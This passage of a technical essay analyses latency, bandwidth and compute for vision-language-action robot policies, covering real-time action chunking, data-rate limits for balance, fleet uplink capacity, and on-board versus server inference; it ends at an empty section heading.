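Other tasks fail more slowly than balance. The ranges below are rough, and they assume an ordinary two-legged robot working at moderate speed.

| Task | Tolerable delay | Effect of a late command |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the torque in a joint | About 1 millisecond | The joint overshoots or vibrates |
| Balancing | Tens of milliseconds | The robot falls |
| Touching a hard surface | About 10 to 100 milliseconds | The hand presses too hard |
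| Grasping an object that stays still | A few tenths of a second | The robot hesitates or misses |
| Walking to a place | About half a second to a second | The robot passes its turning |
| Choosing the next job | Seconds to minutes | The robot stands idle |

Whether balance or contact tolerates less delay can depend on the surface. Suppose a hand moving at 10 cm per second meets a table whose resistance rises by 10 newtons for every millimetre the hand pushes in. If the command to stop arrives 10 milliseconds late, the force reaches 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. If it arrives 100 milliseconds late, the force reaches 100 newtons, which could break a glass. Soft fingertips or a slower approach would allow more time.

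The effect of delay on grasping depends on whether the object is moving. A mug on a shelf stays in place during a 0.3-second delay, but a mug on a conveyor belt travelling at 20 cm per second moves 6 cm in that time.

For walking, Yet and colleagues set deadlines of 0.5 seconds for control that has to react to surroundings and one second for a mode that tolerates more delay. Their test imitated a humanoid robot receiving only four commands: forward, left, right and stop. A robot walking at one metre per second travels another metre during a one-second delay, so it would still need its own sensors to stop for a person who stepped out in front of it. The largest language models can take several seconds to answer, which is comfortably fast enough only for choosing a job.

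### How action chunks hide delay

VLAs can work with delays of a tenth of a second or more because the robot carries out the movements in one action chunk while the server computes the next chunk.

In tests by Black and colleagues, π0.5 produced chunks of 50 movements, each lasting 20 milliseconds. In the simplest arrangement, the robot carried out the first 25, then stopped and waited for a new chunk. Inference took 76 milliseconds without any extra processing, and the network added 10 to 20. The robot therefore stood still for about 90 milliseconds after every half-second of movement, or about 15 per cent of the time.

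Starting the next inference early removes these pauses. If a reply takes $d$ movements to arrive, the robot carries out $d$ more movements from the old chunk in the meantime and skips the first $d$ of the new one. For a chunk of $H$ movements, with a new inference after every $s$, the old chunk lasts long enough if

$$d \le H - s.$$

With $H = 50$ and $s = 25$, chunks can cover a delay of up to 25 movements, or half a second. Longer chunks can cover longer delays. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) used chunks lasting two seconds.

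This slows the robot's reactions to change. Suppose someone moves a cup just after the camera has supplied an image for inference. The policy will not receive another image for 25 movements, and with $d = 6$ its new commands arrive 6 movements after that. The robot spends 31 movements, or 0.62 seconds, reaching for the wrong place. If the cup had moved just before the image, the robot would have responded in 0.12 seconds. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) therefore distinguishes reactivity from an unbroken supply of movements, which it notes guarantees only that the robot works faster.

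Running inference more often would shorten the wait, but it creates more joins between chunks, and consecutive chunks may not fit together. The old chunk might take the hand over an obstacle while the new one takes it underneath. Switching between them makes the arm jerk, and averaging them could send the hand into the obstacle.

### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues' solution, called real-time chunking, has the same aim as KinetIQ's prefix conditioning, which is to make each new chunk continue the old one. It borrows from inpainting, a technique that fills in the missing part of a picture so that it matches the rest. π0.5 creates a chunk by starting with random numbers and refining them in five steps. At each step, real-time chunking pulls the draft towards the movements in the old chunk. The strength of the pull on movement $i$, counting from zero, is

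$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-s \\ 0 & i \ge H-s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}.$$

In a chunk of 16 movements with $d = 4$ and $s = 5$, the first four have a weight of 1, because the robot will have carried them out before the new chunk arrives. The weight falls from 0.71 to 0.01 over the next seven, so the policy can depart further and further from the old plan in response to the new image. The last five extend beyond the old chunk and have a weight of zero. Because delays vary, the program keeps a record of the last ten delays and plans for the longest.

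Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in network cables and folding laundry. They added 100 and then 200 milliseconds to the normal delay, for totals of up to about 320 milliseconds. They measured throughput, the share of a task completed divided by the time it took. Real-time chunking had the same throughput at every delay, whereas throughput fell steadily when the robot stopped to wait. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks could not run with the added delay, because the arms shook enough to trigger the robot's safety stop. These results are encouraging for work on objects that stay where they are, but they are weak evidence about a kitchen in which people keep moving things.

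The pull towards the old chunk requires extra computation, which lengthened inference from 76 to 97 milliseconds. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, avoided this by simulating delays during training, so the policy learned to continue from movements already under way. The total delay fell from 135 to 108 milliseconds. The new version did better than the old one in simulation at delays of two steps or more, and about equally well when real robots built boxes and made espresso. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking*, made the end of the old plan less rigid in the trained version. In one setting, this reduced jerk at high delays by 9.6 per cent. In another, with a shorter transition, the policy solved 80.9 per cent of simulated tasks, compared with 81.5 per cent before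 the change.

### Success rates as delay grows

Jiang and colleagues used π0.5 to compare several methods on LIBERO, a set of simulated handling tasks for a robot arm. One of them, VLASH, estimates where the arm will be when the new chunk begins, but still relies on the old image. Their own method, FutureRTC, also predicts what the cameras will show by then. The table gives success rates in per cent. The real robot they used takes 30 steps a second, so 20 steps would take two-thirds of a second.

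| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch chunks without adjustment | 89.5 | 82.7 | 76.3 | 68.3 |
| Real-time chunking | 89.9 | 83.2 | 77.5 | 73.7 |
| Real-time chunking learned in training | 89.4 | 84.0 | 77.9 | 74.0 |
| VLASH | 88.0 | 83.4 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
| FutureRTC | 94.2 | 92.4 | 91.0 | 88.5 |

Smoother joins therefore made only a modest difference in this test, where the main difficulty was the old image. In a separate comparison with a smaller VLA, SmolVLA, Jiang and colleagues started each new chunk from its first movement with no compensation for delay, and the success rate at a delay of 20 steps was 0.7 per cent. Correcting the robot's estimate of its own position raised it to 5.8 per cent, and predicting the images as well raised it to 67.5 per cent. But the images are predicted mainly from the robot's own planned movements, so they can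 show the arm blocking the camera's view of a cup, but not a child picking the cup up.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the test. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, also ran SmolVLA on LIBERO and found that success with real-time chunking fell from about 75 per cent without delay to about 20 per cent at a delay of 20 steps. Jiang and colleagues measured 58.7 per cent for the same method, VLA and delay. Agouzoul's robot carried out 50 movements from each chunk, compared with 25 in Jiang's test, so it waited longer between images. It also used differently trained weights. The longer wait may explain much of the gap, but neither comparison isolates its effect.

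In most of these benchmarks, the objects also stay still until the robot acts on them. Delay is a much bigger obstacle when the scene changes by itself. *RAVEL* (2026) used a simulation in which objects kept moving while the policy computed. Even its best version succeeded in only 46.9 per cent of attempts, about 11 percentage points more than the previous method.

### Fast loops beside slow ones

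A2C2 held up best in Agouzoul's comparison, succeeding about 70 per cent of the time without delay and 58 per cent with a delay of 20 steps. It adds a small network that adjusts every movement using the latest image while the large model works on the next chunk. VLASH came close at the longest delay, but only when given the robot's true future positions, which a real robot would not have.

Other designs split the policy in a similar way. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, combined a slow vision-language model, which interprets the scene and the instruction, with a fast network that produces movements. The fast network has its own image processor, so it can combine a fresh view with an older interpretation, and the researchers trained it with interpretations of varying age. In simulation, it produced new commands 20 times a second whether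 the slow model had 0.8 or 8 billion parameters. When the two parts had to take turns, the larger model reduced the rate from 9.7 to 4.1 a second. On a real humanoid, the split system completed 23 of 24 pick-and-place trials, against 16 for the version that took turns. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) reports that the slow part of a similar system takes about 319 milliseconds and the fast part 4.6.

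*VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a remote server. A large VLA on the server produced some chunks, and a small predictor designed to run on the robot produced the rest. The predictor took 20.7 milliseconds on an inexpensive processor. On two simulated tasks with changing scenes, the combination beat the VLA alone by 11.0 and 15.5 percentage points while calling the server about half as often. The small predictor had much less general knowledge than the VLA, but it used newer information.

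Animals have a similar division of labour. When a doctor taps a person's knee, a signal travels to the spinal cord and back, and the leg kicks before the brain registers the tap. Slower corrections, which involve the brain, can still keep a person upright. *Response to perturbation during quiet standing resembles delayed state feedback* found that people recover from a sudden push much as the pendulum equation with delay predicts. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites estimates of 0.08 to 0.22 seconds for the human delay in balancing a stick on a fingertip. The division goes further in an octopus, which has roughly two-thirds of its neurons in its arms, and even an arm disconnected from the brain can make a reaching movement.

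These animals are evidence that local loops work well in a body with many moving parts, but they have them for partly different reasons than a robot would. The fastest nerves carry signals at around 100 metres per second, so a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel one metre, while light in a fibre travels 2,000 km in the same time. A robot's inference takes longer than an animal's nerve signals take to travel, and a fast processor in the next room could do some of the work that an octopus has to leave to its arms.

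## How much data a fleet must send and receive

A robot that takes commands from a remote computer needs bandwidth as well as a short delay, and how much bandwidth depends on what the two exchange. An order to fetch a crate fits in a text message, but one minute of uncompressed high-definition video from a single camera is about 11 gigabytes.

### From a command to a full set of weights

*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) introduced VLA-Perf, a program that predicts how fast a VLA could run on different chips and networks. For a 5G network, it assumes an uplink (robot to server) of 80 megabits per second (Mbit/s) and a downlink (server to robot) of 500 Mbit/s. The table uses these speeds, leaves out network latency, and assumes one robot has the whole link.

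| Data | Direction | Size | Time on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task command of 100 characters | Down | 100 bytes | 0.002 milliseconds |
| One command for 14 joints | Down | 28 bytes | Under 0.001 milliseconds |
| Action chunk of 50 such commands | Down | 1.4 kilobytes | 0.02 milliseconds |
| Three small compressed images | Up | 46 kilobytes | 5 milliseconds |
| One second of compressed 1080p video | Up | About 0.6 megabytes | About 60 milliseconds |
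| One second of raw 1080p video | Up | 187 megabytes | 19 seconds |
| Intermediate state of a VLA | Down | 15 megabytes | A quarter of a second |
| Weights of a 2.7-billion-parameter policy | Down | 5.4 gigabytes | 86 seconds |
| Weights of a very large model | Down | 1 terabyte | 4.4 hours |

A 1080p frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels of 24 bits each, so 30 frames a second come to about 1.5 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), nearly 19 times what the uplink can carry. Video compression reduces the rate to roughly 5 Mbit/s, mainly because each frame repeats most of the one before. With compression, however, a lost frame can spoil those that follow it.

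The policy in the table is about the size of π0. Its 2.7 billion weights take two bytes each, or 43.2 gigabits in total, so downloading them at 0.5 gigabits per second takes $43.2/0.5 \approx 86$ seconds. If 100 robots each downloaded a separate copy over one such link, they would need 2.4 hours in total, or 18.5 days for the terabyte model. An operator could shorten this by broadcasting the weights once to all the robots or by sending only the weights that had changed. Updates are rarely urgent, because a robot can keep using its old policy while the new one arrives.

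### How few bits balance needs

Balance is the opposite case, with a tight deadline but very little data to send. The data-rate theorem, from control theory, gives the minimum rate. Nair and Evans proved versions of it for broad classes of system, as did Tatikonda and Mitter.

Suppose a distant controller has narrowed a robot's balance error $\xi$ to a range of 4 cm. For the standing robot described earlier, which has $p \approx 3.3$ per second, errors double every 0.21 seconds, so the range grows to 8 cm in that time. One bit can specify which half of the new range contains the error, which narrows the range to 4 cm again. The controller therefore needs one bit for every doubling. If it receives fewer, the range grows until the controller can no longer determine which way to push.

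In general, the range grows by a factor of $e^{pT}$ in $T$ seconds. A link carrying $R$ bits per second can distinguish $2^{RT}$ cases in that time, so it can divide the range by at most $2^{RT}$. The uncertainty stays within bounds only if

$$2^{RT} \ge e^{pT}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad R \ge \frac{p}{\ln 2}.$$

For this robot, the minimum is $3.3/0.693$, or about 5 bits per second. A body with several unstable motions needs the sum of their minimums. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) states this for systems that change in steps. The smallest capacity for such a system is the sum of the logarithms of its unstable eigenvalues, which are the factors by which each unstable motion grows per step. A robot that can topple sideways as well as forwards would need about 10 bits per second if both motions grew at the same rate.

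This ideal figure assumes that the controller has a perfect model of the body, nobody pushes the robot and every bit arrives instantly. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) notes that disturbances and delays never reduce the necessary rate. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) deals with a controller that knows the system only approximately, as when a robot picks up a box of unknown weight. A good average rate isn't enough on a noisy link, so *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* uses a stricter measure, anytime capacity, which accounts for how reliably the receiver can recover each bit as time passes.

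*Exploiting timing information in event-triggered stabilization of linear systems with disturbances* (2018) describes a laboratory experiment in which two propellers held a pendulum upright. By the theorem this needed 10.56 bits per second, but the researchers stabilised the pendulum with messages containing 8.66. The sensor transmitted only when the error reached a threshold, so the controller also got information from when each message arrived. This worked with a delay of at most 6 milliseconds. *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (2019) also reports this saving for small delays.

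Engineers have little reason to economise this much. Fourteen joint commands of two bytes each, sent 50 times a second, use 11 kilobits per second, and the addressing information on ordinary internet packets roughly doubles that. The total is thousands of times the theoretical minimum but still less than a thousandth of the assumed uplink.

Perception needs far more data because the useful part of an image is not known in advance. A motion sensor measures the robot's lean directly and can send that one number. A camera image may contain a cup, a wet floor or a child's hand, so a robot that relies on a server to interpret the image must send enough of it for the server to find whichever matters.

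### How many cameras fit on one uplink

VLA-Perf's standard robot has three cameras that each supply an image of 224 × 224 pixels, far smaller than a 1080p frame. Uncompressed, the three images come to 3.6 megabits. When the robot sends new images without waiting for the previous answer, VLA-Perf predicts 215.3 inferences per second over 5G. The server's chip could manage 314, so the network is the bottleneck. Each inference therefore uses about

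$$\frac{80}{215.3} \approx 0.37 \text{ megabits},$$

which implies that the images have been compressed about tenfold.

Few robots need 215 inferences per second. At ten per second, each robot uses 3.7 Mbit/s, and the number of robots that could share the uplink is

$$N = \frac{80}{10 \times 0.37} \approx 21.$$

This is an upper limit. VLA-Perf gives the full 80 Mbit/s to one robot, whereas the calculation divides it among a fleet and leaves out packet addresses, interference and data the robots have to resend. If those used up half the capacity, ten robots would fill the link.

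A nearly full link also adds delay. One set of images takes about 4.6 milliseconds to transmit. If all 21 robots took their pictures at the same instant, the last set would arrive almost 0.1 seconds after the first began transmitting. Staggering the cameras would avoid this queue, but it would form again if any disturbance forced several robots to retransmit.

Action chunks let a robot send images less often. A robot that sends new images only every half-second, as in the tests of π0.5 by Black and colleagues, uses 0.74 Mbit/s. The same link could serve about 108 such robots, but they would react more slowly. If each robot instead sent three compressed 1080p streams at 5 Mbit/s per stream, the link could serve only five robots.

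Real capacity in 2025 and 2026 is harder to determine because most of the available figures are manufacturers' claims. Microamp Solutions (2026) puts the limit of 5G and similar systems below 6 gigahertz at about 100 Mbit/s up and 1 Gbit/s down. That upload speed would support 27 of the three-camera robots, but the company promotes private wireless networks and has an interest in making existing networks look inadequate. Qualcomm lists a peak upload speed of 3.7 Gbit/s for a modem used in fixed wireless internet, enough in theory for 1,000 robots. That peak assumes ideal conditions, and it is easier to maintain a good connection to a modem in a fixed position than to a robot walking behind metal shelves.

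Measurements of delay do not fill the gap. In Singapore, Yet and colleagues ran up to 20 inference clients at once on their 5G network while filling the downlink with test traffic. They tested whether AI work would disrupt the timing of radio software on the same computers, and it did not. They did not saturate the uplink, which carries a fleet's camera images.

Robots could send much less data by interpreting the images themselves. A list of 20 objects with their positions might take 200 bytes. But the robot then needs an on-board model good enough to decide what belongs on the list, and some of the most capable models are general-purpose ones that work from images. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot from camera images without special training for the tasks. Its success rate averaged 22.5 per cent over 42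 tasks, compared with 19.3 per cent for the best specialised policy listed in the paper and 6.9 per cent for π0.5. These rates are low, and the paper also notes that the model is slow and expensive. Still, an owner who wants to use such a model remotely has to pay for the bandwidth to send it the robot's camera images.

### Why splitting one model usually loses

Another way to divide the work is to run part of a VLA on the server and the rest in the robot. In π0, the parts that process images and language have about 2.4 billion weights, and the part that produces movements has only 0.3 billion, so it seems sensible to run the large parts on the server and the small one in the robot.

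The difficulty is the amount of data that passes between them. The language part breaks its input into 800 pieces, called tokens, most of them from the camera images. At each of its 18 layers it stores two lists of 256 numbers for every token, and the movement part consults all of them. With two bytes per number, this intermediate state, known as a key-value cache, comes to

$$18 \times 2 \times 256 \times 800 \times 2 \approx 14.7 \text{ million bytes}.$$

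The server would receive about 46 kilobytes of images and send back some 300 times as much data. If it ran the whole model instead, it could send back a finished action chunk of 1.4 kilobytes.

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues calculated that the transfer would take 12.4 milliseconds over 10-gigabit Ethernet (a fast cable connection), 43.7 over WiFi 7 and 257.7 over 5G. Moving the image and language work to the server saves the robot's chip about 26 milliseconds, so the split is slower than running everything on board if the link is wireless, and faster only if it is Ethernet. Even with Ethernet, running the whole model on the server is faster than splitting it, because the movement part takes 26 milliseconds on the robot and less than one on the server.

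These predictions assume ideal links, and the split would do worse on a busy wireless network. They also apply to only one place to cut the model. If the slow part of a system gave the fast part a single list of 2,000 numbers, each update would take only 4 kilobytes. Layered systems such as KinetIQ also avoid the problem, because their layers exchange sub-tasks and target positions, not their internal workings. But the designer has to plan for a low-bandwidth connection from the start, and the fast part then receives less information.

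### If every body had to share every thought

The same arithmetic limits an AI that wants all its bodies to know everything that each of them is thinking. Take the key-value cache as a rough stand-in for a robot's thoughts at one moment. For 100 robots making ten inferences per second, each would have to receive

$$99 \times 118 \text{ megabits} \times 10 \approx 117 \text{ Gbit/s},$$

which is more than 200 times the assumed downlink. A single exchange would take 23 seconds to reach one robot, even with the whole link to itself, and every thought in it would be out of date. Uploading is also slow, since each robot would need about a second and a half to send its own state once. Broadcasting would save repeated transmissions, but each robot would still have to receive the same amount.

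Such an AI could run entirely in one data centre. The robots would send it images and receive movements, and 100 robots would need about 370 Mbit/s of uplink. Sharing the robots' states within the data centre would be easier. The B100, the server chip in VLA-Perf's examples, can read 8,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it could read all 100 states in about 0.2 milliseconds. Using the states would take longer, because the model would have to relate each robot's situation to those of the other 99.

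Alternatively, each body can think separately and tell the others only its conclusions. If each of 100 robots sent the others a 100-byte message ten times a second, each would receive less than 1 Mbit/s. A message like "the left aisle is blocked" is enough for most joint work, but it leaves out whatever the sender did not consider important, such as a stain on the floor that another robot would have recognised as an oil leak. A widely scattered AI with wireless bodies would therefore have to either depend on a central computer or accept that its parts would not know some of what the others had observed.

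### Ocado's warehouse radio

The British online grocer Ocado designed its warehouses so that robots need to send little data. The robots run on a grid of rails above stacked bins and lift out the groceries for each order. According to Ingenia's *Hives of activity*, a central controller plans their routes and clears each robot to move to a particular place, and the robot reports each square as it leaves so that another can enter. Each position is just a row and a column, so the controller doesn't need images to track the robots.

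The timing is more demanding. Ocado (2016) claims that its radio system guarantees contact ten times a second with each of more than 1,000 robots within a 150-metre radius. At its top speed of 4 metres per second, a robot travels 40 cm between contacts. Ocado's engineers rejected ordinary Wi-Fi because it could not communicate with that many robots that often, one of them told Computer Weekly (*Private mobile network powers Ocado's robotic warehouse*).

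Wi-Fi devices normally share a channel by waiting for a gap before they transmit. But two robots too far apart to detect each other's signals may transmit at the same time, and the base station then receives neither message properly. These collisions become more frequent as more devices join. Ocado Innovation's patent *Communication system for allocating resources* gives the usual limit as 64 or 256 devices per base station.

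Ocado and the engineering firm Cambridge Consultants instead adapted 4G mobile technology to the unlicensed frequencies that Wi-Fi uses. The system divides time and frequency into cells and reserves one for each robot, which can get more when it has more to send. The patent describes two kinds of link: narrow ones that carry commands within a fixed range of latency, and wide ones that carry bulkier data without a latency guarantee. A robot sends each packet on a narrow link at least twice, possibly on different frequencies, so interference is less likely to destroy every copy. This avoids waiting for a retransmission and uses little extra bandwidth because the messages are short. Cambridge Consultants' *RCOM User Manual* (2015) describes the radio as providing a "low data rate" connection for commands and status reports.

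According to the company's figures in Ingenia, each robot produces 1 gigabyte of data a day. That averages 93 kbit/s, about one-fortieth of what the three-camera robot would send. Ingenia also reports that each robot generates 5,000 data points 1,000 times a second. That is 432 billion a day, far too many to fit in a gigabyte, so either the robots condense their readings heavily before sending them or one of the figures is wrong. Cambridge Consultants' *Wireless breakthrough for the Ocado Smart Platform* gives a total of 4 terabytes a day for thousands of robots. That averages 370 Mbit/s, the same load that 100 of the three-camera robots would put on an uplink.

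### Figure 03's docking station

A humanoid robot that works in homes cannot rely on a grid, and its cameras produce far more data than Ocado's machines do. The company Figure therefore separates the data the robot needs immediately from the data its developers want later. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues cite Figure's VLA, Helix, as an example of a model that runs on the robot, so the images used for control need not cross a network. Recordings for training can be sent later, when the robot is charging.

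Figure launched its third humanoid, Figure 03, in October 2025 (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). The company claims that the robot can upload data at 10 Gbit/s over a very-high-frequency, millimetre-wave radio link. Walls and bodies easily block such links, so they suit a robot standing at a dock. Coils in the robot's feet charge its battery at the dock at 2 kilowatts, and the company expects commercial robots to upload their data during shift breaks.

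At the dock's full rate of 10 Gbit/s, a terabyte would take about 13 minutes to transfer, compared with nearly 28 hours over the assumed 5G uplink. A robot might record less than that in a day. Six compressed video streams at 5 Mbit/s each produce 108 gigabytes over eight hours, which would transfer through the dock in about a minute and a half. But Figure presents 10 Gbit/s as a capability, and a real dock may be slower.

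Driverless taxis have the same problem and a similar solution. Microwave Journal carries an announcement by two suppliers, Peraso and Virewirx, of a 60-gigahertz link that offloads a taxi's stored data when it returns to its depot to charge, and also sends software updates to the taxi.

If the docks are fast, the building's internet connection becomes the bottleneck. If 100 robots each brought back 108 gigabytes a day, the site would have to send 10.8 terabytes a day to a data centre, which would keep a 1 Gbit/s connection busy around the clock. The owner could send less by selecting the most useful recordings or by processing them on site.

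## Where the computing is done: robot, nearby server or data centre

The owner of a fleet can run its AI on processors inside the robots, on an edge server at the same site, or in a distant data centre. A processor inside a robot needs no network, but it has to be small, light and able to run on a battery. A server can hold much faster chips and share them among many robots, but every answer has to cross the network, which adds a delay. The larger the model, the more the server's speed makes up for that delay.

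### The roofline rule

To run a model, a chip has to fetch numbers from its memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so each operation takes as long as the slower of the two. If an operation needs $F$ calculations and $B$ bytes of data, and the chip can do $P$ calculations and read $M$ bytes per second, the operation takes at least

$$T = \max\left(\frac{F}{P},\ \frac{B}{M}\right).$$

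Engineers call this the roofline model, because a graph of a chip's best possible speed rises with the number of calculations per byte and then levels off, like a roof.

When a large language model answers a single user, memory is usually the bottleneck. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for every token. Suppose the weights take up 100 gigabytes. They would fit on the Jetson Thor, a processor that the chip maker Nvidia sells for robots, which has 128 gigabytes of memory and reads 270 gigabytes per second. Each token would then take at least

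$$\frac{100}{270} \approx 0.37 \text{ seconds},$$

and a plan of 50 tokens at least 18.5 seconds. A B100 server chip, at 8,000 gigabytes per second, could write the same plan in about 0.6 seconds. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, in which case only that part counts.

Faster arithmetic would not help Thor here. A designer can instead shrink the weights or use each weight for more requests every time it is read. A server that answers 16 robots at once can read each weight once and apply it to all 16 requests. Until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, this takes little longer than answering one robot. A chip inside a robot normally serves only that robot, so it can't spread each read across several robots' requests.

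VLAs are easier to run than chatbots because they process all the tokens of an image together. The image and language parts of π0 do several hundred calculations for every byte they read. A B100 can do about 219 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte, so π0 gives it more than enough work to keep its arithmetic units busy. Thor can do 1,481 calculations in the time it takes to read a byte, so it still spends much of its time waiting for memory.

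The part of π0 that produces movements is small, with 0.3 billion weights, but it refines each action chunk in ten steps and reads its weights again at every step. It therefore reads about 5.9 gigabytes per chunk, which takes Thor 22 milliseconds. VLA-Perf, a program by Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, also counts other data and predicts 26 milliseconds. About a ninth of the weights therefore accounts for half of the total time. On a B100, making a chunk five times as long adds only 11 per cent to the total time, because the chip reads the same weights either way.

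### Predicted speeds on board and on a server

VLA-Perf adds up the roofline times of all the operations in a model, plus the time needed to send any data over a network. The table gives its predictions in inferences per second, excluding network delays, for π0 and three larger hypothetical policies that Jiang, Clemons and colleagues designed from existing parts. The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for desktop computers.

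| Policy | Jetson Thor | RTX 4090 | B100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, 2.7 billion weights | 19.0 | 32.2 | 314.4 |
| 9.1 billion weights | 3.9 | 8.0 | 73.6 |
| 16.7 billion weights | 2.1 | Does not fit | 39.7 |
| 81.3 billion weights | Does not fit | Does not fit | 9.6 |

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues treat ten inferences per second as acceptable, so Thor is fast enough for π0 but for none of the larger policies. The largest needs 163 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but it would fit on Thor at half a byte per weight, possibly with some loss of accuracy. Reading the weights would still take about a third of a second per chunk, partly because the chip reads the movement part's 11.7 billion weights ten times. Action chunks could cover that delay for a robot picking up stationary objects.

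Using past images also favours a server. π0 responds only to its current images, but a policy that searches for a lost object needs a record of where it has already looked. If π0 kept 1,000 earlier sets of images, or 100 seconds' worth at ten sets per second, VLA-Perf predicts that a B100 would still run 11.7 inferences per second, while Thor would run 1.3.

Over a network, the comparison depends on the connection. These are the predicted times from taking the images to receiving the action chunk:

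| Where π0 runs | Connection | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Thor inside the robot | None | 52.6 |
| B100 on site | 10-gigabit Ethernet | 3.3 |
| B100 on site | WiFi 7 | 8.4 |
| B100 on site | 5G | 27.8 |
| B100 on site | 4G | 73.0 |
| B100 in a nearby data centre | Wired | 23.4 |
| B100 in a distant data centre | 4G | 273.4 |

A B100 reached over 5G takes about half as long as Thor, while one reached over 4G takes longer than Thor. The distant data centre is 100 milliseconds away in each direction, which makes it the slowest choice for π0, at 273 milliseconds. It would compare better with a larger policy, because the network accounts for about 270 of those milliseconds and would add the same amount to any policy that used the same images. For the policy with 9.1 billion weights, the distant B100 would take about 284 milliseconds and Thor 256. For the one with 16.7 billion, it would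 take about 295 milliseconds and Thor 476.

A robot that does its computing on board can gain some speed by running the slow language part of its policy less often. If Thor updates that part five times a second and uses the rest of its time for images and movements, VLA-Perf predicts 27.8 new chunks per second, compared with 19.0 when the parts run in turn. The same change adds almost no speed over 5G, because the network is the bottleneck.

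### Measured speeds

VLA-Perf's figures are upper limits on speed, because they are calculated as if every operation reached the chip's maximum rates and the software added no delay. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues checked them against a version of π0 that other engineers had tuned for the RTX 4090. VLA-Perf predicted 14.7 milliseconds with one camera and 30.4 with three, while the real system took 20.0 and 36.8. The real system thus reached between 73 and 83 per cent of the predicted speed. This is good agreement for such a simple rule, but the check covered only one chip and unusually well-tuned software, and the predictions for Thor, the B100 and the networks had no comparable check.

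Ordinary software can be much slower than VLA-Perf predicts. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs*, measured π0 at 246 milliseconds on Thor, 102 on an RTX 4090 and 921 on the Jetson Orin, another Nvidia processor for robots. Thor took almost five times as long as predicted, even though Zhou and colleagues describe a π0 that refines each chunk in four steps and VLA-Perf assumes ten. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, so the gap shows only roughly how much the software slows the model. Zhou and colleagues' improved software ran up to 2.9 times as fast on graphics processors, with only a small loss of success.

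Thor takes 246 milliseconds to produce a chunk, or about four chunks per second. This is below the ten that Jiang, Clemons and colleagues want but enough for π0's usual routine of one chunk every half second. The owner of a large fleet may care more about price. Zhou and colleagues list Thor at $3,400 and Intel's B60 graphics card at $599. The B60 took 307 milliseconds, only a quarter longer than Thor, but used about five times as much energy.

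Adamopoulos and colleagues ran four VLAs on a Thor limited to 70 watts and on two kinds of server chip reached over WiFi 7, and included the network in their measurements. The server's answers arrived up to three times as fast, even for a small policy such as SmolVLA. These results match the prediction that a good server nearby is faster than the robot's own processor when the radio link is good. The comparison is less informative about a crowded building, where an occasional long delay can do more harm than a slightly slower average.

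### From 64 robots to a million

Robion, the factory server that answered 64 robots with four graphics processors, serves so many robots per processor by exploiting the different hardware needs of the two parts of a VLA. The image and language part mostly needs arithmetic and the movement part mostly needs memory, so each leaves idle much of what the other uses. When π0 handled four requests at a time on an RTX 6000 Pro, a server card, the image and language part used 52 per cent of the chip's main arithmetic units and the movement part used 15 per cent.

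Robion therefore runs the two parts at the same time for different groups of robots, so the chip produces movements for one group while it interprets images for the next. Robion also limits how much of the chip the image and language part can occupy, so that the movement part always has room, and it serves the requests closest to their deadlines first. In tests with one VLA at a time, Robion could serve on average 1.5 times as many robots as a server that ran each VLA as a single unit. A typical VLA takes up about 10 gigabytes, so several different ones can share a chip with 80 or 96 gigabytes of memory.

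Sixteen robots per processor sounds cheap enough to scale up. At the same ratio, a million robots would need

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{16} = 62{,}500 \text{ processors}.$$

The calculation is based on an experiment with a single server. A million robots would work at many sites, and if each site had its own server, some of the capacity would go to waste. With 20 robots at each of 50,000 sites, every site would need two processors, or 100,000 in total. Sites that had to run without interruption would also need spares. Moving the processors to regional data centres would reduce the waste but lengthen the delay.

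The 2 per cent of answers that Robion delivered late would also matter more in some jobs than in others. A robot that asks for a chunk twice a second would receive a late one every 25 seconds on average. It might not pause if its previous chunk still had movements left, but a robot catching an object on a conveyor belt could miss it.

The number of processors needed also depends on the size of the policy. Robion was designed for VLAs with one to five billion weights. A B100 running the 81-billion-weight policy from VLA-Perf could serve about five robots at two inferences per second each, so a million robots would need about 200,000 B100s. Processing several requests together would lower that number. For π0, the same calculation gives 157 robots per B100, about ten times as many as Robion served per processor with its mix of eight models and its deadlines. Better chips and software could close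 part of that gap.

Shared computing would still probably be cheaper than a powerful processor in every robot. A million Thors at $3,400 each would cost $3.4 billion. Buying 62,500 server processors would cost as much only if each were priced at about $54,000. This comparison leaves out the networks, the buildings and the small computers that the robots would still need for balance. On-board inference also drains the robot's battery, which is another reason to use a server.

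### Frontier language models as pilots

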